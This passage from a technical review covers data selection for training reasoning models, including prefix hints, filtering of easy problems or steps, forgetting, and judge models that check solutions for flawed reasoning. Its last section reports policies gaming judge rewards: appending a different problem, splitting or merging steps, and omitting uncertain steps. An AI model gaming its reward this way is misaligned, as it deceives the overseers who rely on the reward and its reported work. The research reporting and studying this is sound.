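| Fine-tuning on human prefixes with the model's correct continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without prefixes | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |

The method in the third row closely resembles state reset, and its results are a warning for fine-tuning pipelines. Training this way also lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 38.1%. Ding and colleagues' models did not show this loss, perhaps because they had not already learned a long reasoning style that human-written steps could disrupt.

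POPE's advantage was larger when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems. Without prefixes, the single-attempt success rate on hard problems fell to 2.2%, compared with 14.0% with them, because training concentrated on problems that already earned rewards.

Prefixes seem to help because the model revisits the given steps and learns to reach similar points by itself. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase the prefix, it solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it.

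The partial solutions don't have to come from humans. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, sampled a model until it had solved each of 1,000 hard problems once, then cut three prefixes from each correct solution. The best alternative to their method, PrefixRL, fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the computation, even including the computation used to find those solutions. It raised a Llama model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 38.2% to 61.3%.

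Rare successes are the most likely to be false positives, but they may do limited damage because the model never trains on the prefix itself. On one problem, most prefixes mentioned a theorem that turned out to be a poor approach, and the model gradually switched to another.

PrefixRL fixes its prefixes before training, so they give too much help as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts prefix length every ten training steps to keep the success rate near 50%, where the model learns most from GRPO, and shortens the prefixes to zero by the end of training. With the same training compute, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.2% on unseen hard problems without prefixes, compared with 36.2% when trained with fixed prefixes and 30.1% with ordinary GRPO. The compute totals exclude the initial measurements of difficulty.

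Qu and colleagues found no need to adjust the length, and suggest this is because reasoning models backtrack. Beliaev tested his models with their long-reasoning mode off, which may explain the difference.

### What the guidance depends on

All these methods need a trusted source. Showing the answer requires a correct reference answer, and state reset requires a correct worked solution. Ding and colleagues' feedback method requires both a worked solution and a stronger model. PrefixRL can work without human solutions, but it needs a reliable checker to identify the model's own correct solutions. None of these methods makes problems without an automatic check usable for training.

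Guidance also makes wrong reference answers more dangerous. The policy may rarely produce a wrong reference answer unaided, but it can write a justification for one that appears in the prompt. If 3% of reference answers are wrong and the hint raises coverage to 98.5%, at least half of the mislabelled problems must be in the training data with solutions that justify a wrong answer.

Qu and colleagues expect that on some problems the model will lack the knowledge to use even a correct partial solution, and that it may then have to train on the solution directly.

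## Leaving out what the model already does reliably

Besides adding solutions to hard problems through extra attempts or hints, a pipeline can train less on easy problems, which also saves computation. In the three-band example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 and eight attempts per problem, dropping the easy band leaves 240 medium and 8 hard solutions, which raises the hard band's share from 1% to 3%. Moving the 800 easy-band attempts to hard problems raises coverage of the hard band from 8% to 15%. Medium problems then make up most of the kept set, but over repeated rounds they become easy and the pipeline drops them too.

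### Removing whole problems

In BFS-Prover, Xin and colleagues begin each round by looking for easy proofs to discard. They start with about 900,000 formal statements that have no proofs. At each state, the policy proposes steps through beam search, which writes several texts in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones, in this case 32. Beam search involves no randomness, so the policy can prove the statements solved this way using its most probable steps. The pipeline removes these statements and leaves their proofs out of the training data, even though the proofs are new.

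A second search tries the remaining statements, this time randomly sampling two, four or eight steps at each state. The pipeline adds the steps of every successful proof to the data from earlier rounds and also removes the newly proved statements. If the round was productive, Xin and colleagues train a new policy from the base model on all the data collected so far. Otherwise, they refine the current policy with direct preference optimization, pairing a step from a successful proof with one that Lean rejected in the same state.

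The filter also removes some nontrivial theorems, because 32 candidates per state make a fairly wide search. A theorem that the filter keeps and the sampled search then proves may need an unlikely step, or it may just have a long proof. A narrower search goes deeper for the same amount of computation, so the procedure probably favours long proofs as well as unusual ones.

When a pipeline checks only final answers, removing easy problems increases the share of kept solutions that are unsound. Lean pipelines don't have this problem because Lean checks the whole proof. In the three-band example, if unsound attempts reach the reference answer 2% of the time, 2.9% of the kept solutions are unsound. Removing the easy band, whose solutions are nearly all sound, raises that share to 9.8%.

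### Removing single steps

A long proof of a hard theorem still consists largely of routine steps, so filtering by problem leaves many easy steps in the training data. In BFS-Prover-V2, Xin and colleagues therefore filter individual steps. They score each step by its negative log-probability, which is higher for steps the policy considers less likely. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, and they discard both tails and train on the middle.

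Xin and colleagues argue that the most likely steps, such as basic simplifications, teach the policy nothing new and can make it overfit and explore less. They distrust the most surprising steps because many of the examples they read were needlessly elaborate, though Lean had accepted them as valid. A typical one applied a powerful general-purpose command, with many unnecessary parameters, to a simple problem that a more direct step would have solved. They worry that such examples teach the policy to write complicated or irrelevant steps. The *OptProver* experiments are consistent with this concern, since training on textbook proofs did less damage when the most surprising ones were removed.

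But the same cutoff can remove rare steps that matter. In the earlier example of a problem with a 1% success rate, the policy finds the key first step 2% of the time and then finishes correctly half the time. Suppose the rest of the solution has five steps with a probability of 87% each. A filter that kept only steps with probabilities between 5% and 80% would discard the whole solution, because the key step falls below that range and the others fall above it.

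The loss would be serious, because raising the key step's probability from 2% to 10% would multiply the success rate by five, while perfecting the other five steps could at most double it. The policy might still learn the key step indirectly if training on similar steps makes that step likely enough to pass the filter in a later round.

Value could distinguish a key step from a needlessly elaborate one, which probability alone can't do. The key step raises the value of the state from 0.01 to 0.5, while an elaborate step on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time barely changes the value. A filter could discard surprising steps only when they add little value, but it would have to estimate the value before and after each one. Xin and colleagues don't test such a rule.

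Length may also affect which steps the filter removes. If the negative log-probability is summed over all the tokens in a step, long steps look surprising even when every token is fairly predictable. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token step has a probability of 35% and a 50-token step has a probability of 0.5%. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

### Solving old problems again

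In most rounds, BFS-Prover-V2 continues training the current policy on the new data. Xin and colleagues found that scores eventually level off this way, and they think the policy settles into a few styles of proof and stops discovering others. This is the kind of narrowing that Bu and colleagues proved for a simplified model. When it happens, the pipeline performs what Xin and colleagues call a "soft reset":

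1. The current policy searches again for proofs of all the problems from earlier rounds. It often finds shorter and more direct ones, without the detours of the originals.
2. A stricter version of the step filter discards a much larger share of the steps.
3. The remaining steps replace all the existing training data, and a new policy trains on them from a general pretrained model.

The new policy scores lower at first. After further rounds of search and training, it recovers and passes the previous peak.

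The new proofs come from the policy that had stopped improving, so any extra variety probably comes from restarting with the pretrained model, not from the data. Replacing old proofs with shorter ones may even reduce variety if the old ones used different methods. The reset also requires searching the whole collection again, by then about 3 million statements. Xin and colleagues show the score rising after each reset, but they have no comparison run that continued without a reset.

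### Benchmark scores and missing comparisons

The two provers' headline scores on the miniF2F test set are 72.95%, from February 2025, and 95.08%, from September 2025. Two other systems, both published in July 2025, had already passed the second score:

| System | Published | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7 billion parameters | February 2025 | 72.95% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | September 2025 | 82.4% |
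| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | September 2025 | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters, with planner | September 2025 | 95.08% |
| Delta-Prover | July 2025 | 95.9% |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% |

Seed-Prover's score leaves almost no room for improvement, so miniF2F can no longer separate the best provers. BFS-Prover-V2 set a record among systems that write proofs one step at a time. It also scored 41.4% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, compared with 37.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

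The step filter can account for only part of the 22-point rise between the two versions. About nine points come from the planner, a general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) that breaks a theorem into smaller lemmas for the prover, and almost four come from the larger model. The remaining nine or so are the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter provers, which differ in much more than the filter. The second started from the finished first version, trained on about three times as many statements, went through the resets, and used different search settings.

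No published ablation isolates either filter from these other changes. For the first version, Xin and colleagues compare fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by preference optimization, but they don't train a policy on the proofs the beam search found. For the second, they don't train a policy on unfiltered steps. A fair test would train two policies with the same statements, searches and number of training steps, but filter the data for only one.

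### Groups without a training signal

In reinforcement learning, better-controlled experiments are available. GRPO already ignores groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because it scores attempt *i* in a group of *n* by its *advantage*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward. In such a group, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A group of attempts at a problem with success rate *p* has mixed results with probability

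$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of a mix of successes and failures, which GRPO needs to learn from the problem, falls from 57% at a success rate of 0.9 to 8% at 0.99. GRPO therefore gradually stops learning from problems as the policy masters them, although it still spends computation attempting them.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much this built-in filter matters. They started from plain Reinforce, an older method that gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1 without comparing attempts at the same problem, so every group affects the policy. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops groups that are all correct or all wrong. They also tested RAFT++, a version of RAFT that trains only on correct attempts and limits how far one update can move the policy. The table gives average accuracy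 on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Attempts that affect the policy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | All correct attempts | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | Those in mixed groups | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those in mixed groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Reinforce-Rej matches GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the choice of groups seems to explain most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce. When Xiong and colleagues removed each kind of group separately from the LLaMA model's training, dropping the all-wrong groups gave nearly all of the benefit, and dropping only the all-correct groups helped little. Dropping both gave a slightly higher reward than dropping the all-wrong groups alone and kept the policy's output more varied.

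Groups in which every attempt is wrong probably harm training with plain Reinforce, because the update makes each attempt less likely without indicating a better one. Wrong reference answers could add to the harm by causing sound solutions to be penalised, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

These results weakly support leaving out what the model already does well. RAFT++ trains on every correct attempt, including those at problems the policy always solves, and scores within a point of GRPO on both models. Its output did lose variety much faster than GRPO's, and its early lead began to disappear after about 100 rounds, which fits Xin and colleagues' concern about easy steps. However, RAFT++ also ignores wrong attempts, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to that.

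### Choosing problems before or after the attempts

Mixed groups become rarer as the policy improves, so later methods try to fill each batch with them. Dynamic sampling, part of a training method called DAPO, keeps drawing new problems and discarding the all-correct and all-wrong groups until the batch is full. Kong and colleagues compared it with four other rules for training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH:

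| Rule | How it chooses problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | With equal probability | 44.09% |
| Curriculum | All problems first, then only the two hardest levels | 44.44% |
| Prioritised | More often if the latest success rate was low | 44.66% |
| Dynamic sampling | Discards groups without mixed results | 45.52% |
| Kong and colleagues' method | Half slightly above the model's ability, half slightly below | 45.89% |

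Dynamic sampling gained 1.4 points over random choice, but each training step took 2.33 times as long as with Kong and colleagues' method, because it discards many of the attempts it generates. On programming problems the two methods scored almost the same, 18.32% and 18.24%, compared with 15.24% for random choice. The rules that simply favour hard problems gained little on mathematics, partly because they select many problems that the policy can't solve at all.

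A perfect score in one group is also weak evidence that the policy has mastered a problem. Kong and colleagues examined two problems that the policy had solved in every attempt when it last trained on them. In 32 further attempts at each, it solved one every time and the other 69% of the time. A policy that solves a problem 69% of the time will solve it eight times in a row about 5% of the time. A rule that permanently removes problems after one perfect group will therefore gradually remove some that the policy still needs.

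DeepSearch, which runs Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning, removes problems much sooner. Wu and colleagues sample four attempts at each problem and keep only problems with a success rate below 25%, so a single correct attempt removes a problem. In the three-band example, this would remove nearly all the easy problems, 76% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. They repeat the test after each phase of training and do not bring back removed problems.

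Wu and colleagues store correct solutions from the search, partly to prevent the policy from forgetting solved problems. But by their definition, the store receives only solutions to problems that still fail the 25% test. This avoids searching those problems again, but it gives the policy no further training on problems that already pass the test.

### Whether dropping easy problems causes forgetting

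The main objection to all these filters is that a model may lose abilities it is no longer trained on. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes this risk in preliminary experiments, where removing every problem with a perfect success rate made the policy's updates unstable. Keeping those problems in a separate pool and drawing from it 10% of the time stabilised training and still saved computation, but the report gives no accuracy figures for the comparison.

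Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in more detail in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. All problems share the same model parameters, so an update that improves one solution can damage another. GRPO doesn't correct the policy on a mastered problem until the problem comes up again and an attempt at it fails. The correction is then strong, because a single failure among eight attempts has an advantage of −2.65, while each success has 0.38.

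The ReMind method puts a quarter of newly mastered problems in a queue. Queued problems make up 10% of every fifth batch, so reviews are about 2% of training. The policy makes new attempts at each reviewed problem. If all of them succeed, the problem leaves the queue. Otherwise, it goes to the back.

Of 1,275 such reviews, 269 (21%) produced at least one failure. This figure overstates forgetting, because some problems enter the queue after a lucky run. With groups of eight attempts, a policy with a constant 97% solve rate on these problems would fail at least once in about 22% of reviews without having forgotten anything.

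A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Qin and colleagues had the same version of the policy review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed group fell behind the immediate group in the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts.

They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the 123,000 image problems from *MMFineReason* that a smaller model had never solved. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for different amounts and kinds of review.

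| Problems reviewed | Share of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0% | 60.25% |
| ReMind's queue | about 1% | 62.98% |
| ReMind's queue | about 2% | 64.06% |
| ReMind's queue | about 4% | 63.19% |
| ReMind's queue | about 10% | 62.83% |
| Random earlier problems | about 2% | 62.92% |
| Random mastered problems | about 2% | 62.40% |

A small amount of review was enough, and larger amounts helped less, perhaps because they displaced new problems. Three further runs with the 2% setting averaged 64.18% and differed by less than 0.1 points, so the gain over GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance, although Qin and colleagues report only one GRPO run. Review also helped when training already used dynamic sampling, raising the average from 61.02% to 64.46%.

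Repeating random earlier problems, whether or not the policy had mastered them, produced about 70% of ReMind's gain, slightly more than repeating random mastered problems did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any problem a second time. But the timing also matters, since a second full pass through the data with ordinary GRPO ended at 49.7% on the validation problems, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

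Review mainly helped on problems that the policy solved only some of the time. Among validation problems that the original model solved in up to half of its attempts, the trained model could no longer solve 6.8% at all with ReMind, compared with 11.0% without it. Review made almost no difference on problems the original model had never solved. Both versions solved about 500 of the 700 validation problems at some point during training, so review helped the policy retain solutions but not find more.

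Evidence from fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is more mixed. Tong and colleagues' small datasets left out some easy problems, and adding one solution for each missing problem raised accuracy on grade-school problems by about eight points. But Lin, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only the unsolved problems in *MMFineReason* worked nearly as well as using the whole dataset. How much easy material a model needs probably depends on what it learned in pretraining and on whether the harder solutions contain the same basic steps.

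BFS-Prover has some protection against forgetting because its training data include human-written proofs and the routine steps within long proofs. BFS-Prover-V2 also returns to old problems at each reset. Xin and colleagues could measure forgetting directly at these resets by counting the theorems that an earlier policy proved and the current one can't, but they don't report that number.

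## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Making extra attempts, giving hints and removing easy problems can all raise the share of flawed solutions in the kept set, because the filter still tests only final answers. A second check covers the reasoning of the attempts that pass.

Suppose the policy makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems with *p* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.02. The answer check accepts 100 sound attempts and 198 unsound ones, so 66% of the accepted attempts are unsound. A judging model then rejects 80% of the unsound attempts and 10% of the sound ones. That leaves 90 sound attempts and about 40 unsound ones, which reduces the unsound share to 31%.

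In general, a judge that catches a fraction *c* of flawed attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of sound ones multiplies the odds of a flaw by

$$\frac{1-c}{1-f},$$

which is 0.22 here. A second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would bring the flawed share down to 9%.

The judge also makes it safer to collect the same number of solutions for every problem. In the three-band example, with forty accepted solutions per problem, the judge cuts contamination across the whole set from 24% to about 11%. Each hard problem needs about 3,090 attempts instead of 1,342, but 28 of its forty solutions are sound instead of 13.

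### Five kinds of second check

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review a sample | Most flaws, including missing arguments | Everything outside the sample | Expert time |
| Process reward model scores each step | Local errors, such as a wrong calculation | Fluent but wrong steps, missing arguments | Labelled steps for training |
| Judging model locates the first error | Errors and gaps within its ability | Flaws in problems it can't solve | Thousands of generated tokens per solution |
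| Agreement between independent solutions | Isolated lucky answers, some wrong reference answers | Mistakes that the model often repeats | Many attempts per problem |
| Formal proof | Every invalid step | Statements that don't match the problem | Translation, proof search and checking |

Human review is too slow to clean a whole dataset. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours marking 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, or about two and a half hours each. At $27.50 an hour, the rate Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) paid annotators for *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, that would be about $69 per solution.

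Reviewers can still measure contamination from a sample if they sample each difficulty band separately. In the three-band example with eight attempts per problem, the hard band supplies 2% of the accepted attempts but 55% of the flawed ones. By reading 100 solutions from that band, reviewers could estimate its flawed share to within about nine percentage points. Human reviewers can't judge every problem either. Mang and colleagues discarded four of 170 problems because the problems were too hard for the annotators or the solutions were unclear.

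Agreement between solutions is better at finding bad reference answers than bad reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes sampling 16 responses to each problem and dropping problems where most responses agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This works only if the model is strong enough, because the rule also discards a correctly labelled problem when a weak model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts. The report gives a related reason for not relying on a weaker model to filter problems by difficulty: that model would probably have thrown out many hard problems as unsolvable.

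Process reward models are quick to run because they output scores instead of written criticism. Their training data biases them towards approval, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). Even wrong solutions usually begin with several correct steps, so correct labels outnumber incorrect ones. As a result, the trained model tends to reward steps that are fluent and locally plausible. Labels inferred from continuations also contain the errors described earlier.

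### How well models detect flawed solutions

A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed, and its *recall* is the share of flawed solutions that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table covers solutions with correct final answers. The first five rows come from the *FAPO* paper, in which Ding and colleagues used human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench. The last row comes from 859 solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators checked.

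| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| *FAPO*'s trained judge, 4 billion parameters | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0% | 97.0% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct is overly critical, as Ding and colleagues found many judges to be. It catches nearly every flawed solution, but three in ten of the solutions it flags are not flawed.

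Mang and colleagues report much higher precision for Gemini, 98.1%, because they count sound solutions as the class to be detected. Gemini flagged 388 solutions, and people judged 93 of those to be sound. Those 93 were 17% of all sound solutions, so the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that Gemini wrongly flags very few solutions.

Gemini would still be a useful filter with these error rates. In the example with 10,000 attempts, it would leave 83 sound attempts and about six flawed ones, so 7% of the remaining attempts would be flawed. On easy problems, where only 0.2% of accepted attempts are flawed, about 99% of the attempts it rejected would be sound. Losing them would do little harm, since easy problems have plenty of solutions, but it would waste computation. Judging only the harder bands would avoid most of that waste.

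Older judges did worse in the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, but the prompt told them to output only "True" or "False", so they could not work through a solution in writing. The test may therefore understate what the same models could do with a better prompt.

On harder problems, weak judges are too lenient instead of too critical. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B passed about 98% of the sound solutions and caught only about 16% of the flawed ones. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 90% over sound and flawed solutions. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on these solutions, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench.

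A judge may object to trivial faults in a solution it can follow, but it has nothing specific to object to when it can't follow the solution. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, likewise finds that judges miss more flaws on problems beyond their ability. This weakens training filters, because flawed solutions are concentrated on hard problems. If the judge in the 10,000-attempt example caught only 40% of flawed attempts instead of 80%, the flawed share would be 57%, not much below the original 66%.

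Newer models still have this weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests judges on advanced proofs, judges still had the most trouble rejecting invalid ones. They also sometimes rejected an invalid proof for an incorrect reason. Requiring a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict lowered their average accuracy on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100 under this stricter rule.

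A judge that checks one step at a time cannot detect some faults. For example, a solution can find a root numerically by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval, when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step is valid, but the solution contains none of the intended reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* applied a step checker to solutions with correct answers. The checker passed 14.7% of the solutions that used such shortcuts and flagged small slips in 53.0% of those that did not.

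Checking the steps matters more for AI agents, which act through tools. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge given only the outcome detected 34% of the runs in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while a 14-billion-parameter judge that examined the steps detected all of them.

Smaller models can sometimes judge proofs well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With a set of specialised prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

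All these checks examine only the text the policy writes. Mang and colleagues studied "miracle steps", in which a confused derivation jumps to the correct result. They asked the policy for answers without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This suggests that the policy could often produce the answer without the derivation, perhaps from memory.

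A judge can reject a visible gap in the reasoning, but a policy could also write a valid derivation that had no influence on its answer. Yu and colleagues addressed this by directly rewarding the reasoning's influence and completeness as well as the answer. Influence and completeness both improved, and accuracy was the same as when only answers were rewarded.

### How FAPO trains and uses a small judge

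*FAPO*, or flawed-aware policy optimization, applies a judge during reinforcement learning. A large judge would be too slow for this, so Ding and colleagues trained a small one. They collected solutions to competition problems from Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and kept those with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B then checked each solution three times, locating the first error or reporting that there was none. A solution stayed in the training data only if all three results matched.

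The labels came from another model, Qwen3-32B. Asking it three times removes unstable labels, but not the errors it makes consistently. It may also remove the solutions that are hardest to judge.

Ding and colleagues used about 85,000 of these examples to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If the judge correctly calls a solution flawed but misplaces the error, it loses

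$$\frac{|\hat t-t^*|}{n},$$

where $\hat t$ is the step it names, $t^*$ is the labelled step and *n* is the number of steps. For a ten-step solution with an error at step 4, naming step 7 earns 0.7. Without this term, the judge could earn the full reward by guessing that a solution was flawed. The finished judge slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B, its own source of labels, on the human-labelled test.

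During training of the policy, each attempt receives one of three rewards:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{correct answer, no flaw found}\\ 1-\lambda & \text{correct answer, flaw found}\\ -1 & \text{wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

The default is λ = 1, so a flawed solution with the right answer gets a reward of 0. GRPO then makes that solution more or less likely depending on the other attempts in its group. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight attempts.

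| Attempts in the group | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

When λ = 1, flawed solutions are reinforced until sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, and discouraged after that. This timing follows from Ding and colleagues' view that flawed solutions help only early in training. For other values of λ, the switch comes when the ratio of sound to wrong attempts passes 2/λ − 1.

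This rule gives little protection on the hardest problems. If a group contains one flawed solution and seven wrong ones, the flawed solution has an advantage of 2.65 with or without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in reward. At a success rate of 1%, most groups contain no sound attempt, so the policy learns from flawed solutions as before.

The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after ordinary GRPO and after *FAPO*. The last two columns give flawed solutions among those with correct answers.

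| Benchmark | Accuracy | Flawed, judged by Qwen3-32B | Flawed, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |

Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The reduction in flaws is less certain, because Qwen3-32B had supplied the training judge's labels and may miss the same flaws as that judge, and the human check covered only 20 solutions per benchmark and model. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, a large share of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

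Ding and colleagues also varied when training a 7-billion-parameter model switches from tolerating flawed solutions to penalizing them. The score was 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when the penalty began once sound attempts outnumbered wrong ones two to one, 36.8 with the default setting, and 39.6 when the penalty began with only half as many sound attempts as wrong ones. These ratios describe the settings better than the paper's λ values, which conflict with its own formula. Less tolerance worked better throughout the range they tested, so it remains unclear how much early tolerance the policy needs.

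The judge increased training time by less than 20%. Its share of the computation falls as the policy's solutions get longer, because the judge's output stays at 3,000 to 4,000 tokens.

### Rubrics written for each problem

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a scoring guide for each problem, with criteria such as checking that a division by *x* is valid, and then to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. This model detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar model that had only a list of common flaws and 0.38 for a process reward model. Of the solutions with a perfect score, 17.6% were still flawed.

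The guides take one call to Gemini per problem. Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200.

They then used the scores as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base. In their evaluation, miracle steps fell to 50, from 175 with rewards for answers alone. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which Gemini judged at least one of 1,024 attempts sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini wrote the guides, supplied the training scores and judged the results, though human checks found no sign that its judgments favoured the rubric-trained model.

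### How a judge can favour easy problems

A judge can bring back the skew towards easy problems even if its error rate is the same for every step. Suppose it wrongly faults 2% of sound steps and rejects any solution with a faulted step. It then rejects 10% of sound solutions with 5 steps, 26% of those with 15 and 55% of those with 40. If these are the typical lengths for the three bands, the ratio of sound easy solutions to sound hard ones rises from 90:1 to about 182:1.

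The clearest evidence that stricter checks can disproportionately remove hard problems comes from programming, where each additional test is another chance to reject a correct solution. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) filtered solutions with one to four model-written tests, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 solutions from each filtered set. Requiring two tests instead of one raised accuracy by about three points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the problems that another model rated as hard.

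Many of the rejected programs may have been correct. In a human review, 49% of the solutions that failed the automatic tests passed tests written by programmers. Gureja and colleagues also found that a training set with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones gave accuracy six points higher than one with the proportions reversed. Both sets allowed solutions that failed some tests. On a fixed set of problems, training on solutions that passed the tests gave accuracy three points higher than training on solutions that failed.

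For judges that read reasoning, the evidence is mixed. Mang and colleagues' counts allow a rough test, because they separate Gemini's mistakes by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Sound solutions | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 272 | 18% |
| AMC 2023 | 129 | 13% |
| OlympiadBench | 112 | 16% |
| AIME 2024 | 42 | 19% |

The rejection rate doesn't rise clearly with difficulty, so this judge would have added little skew by rejecting sound solutions. But Mang and colleagues had already removed about 1,000 of 10,000 training problems because Gemini, the judge, answered them incorrectly. Some of those may have had wrong reference answers, but the rule also removes problems that are too hard for Gemini.

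Selection can also favour longer solutions. *CoLD* (2025) found that process reward models give higher scores to wordier steps with the same content. A filter that uses these scores would favour padded solutions, which don't necessarily solve harder problems.

Unusual reasoning seems harder to judge. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested judges on real students' solutions, and every judge badly misgraded at least 26% of them. But judges often accepted work that was only roughly correct, so the errors don't show a consistent bias against unfamiliar methods.

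The choice of judge also affects which solutions remain. On the same 300 solutions in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Gureja and colleagues had two models choose correct programs for training, and the models' selections overlapped by only 49%. An audit should therefore compare difficulty, length and coverage before and after the judge, as well as before and after the answer check.

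Rejecting more attempts at hard tasks can still be worthwhile. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, a verifier removed about half of the attempts in a harder dataset and 28% in an easier one. Training on the remaining attempts raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 for the harder set and from 56.0 to 56.4 for the easier one. Neither gain clearly exceeds the reported variation in the scores, so both are weak evidence.

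### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

Repeated filtering keeps reducing the share of flawed solutions if the judge misses flaws at random, but not if it always misses the same kind. In the example at the start, the first round leaves 31% flawed solutions. Suppose the next policy reproduces that mixture exactly and the same judge filters its attempts. If the judge's misses are random, the flawed share falls to 9%. If the remaining flaws are all of a kind it never detects, it keeps every flawed solution but still rejects 10% of the sound ones, so the flawed share rises to 33%.

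Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy can search for such flaws. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways in which policies exploited a judge trained without reference answers:

- The policy added a different problem to its response, and the judge gave full marks for that one.
- When the reward included the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps.
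- When the reward was divided by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

With safeguards against these tricks, the same approach outperformed rewards based on reference answers on competition mathematics.

Ding and colleagues found a related problem when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The policy left out the steps it was uncertain about. In *VeriGate* (2026), when a process reward model was the only reward, its scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat.

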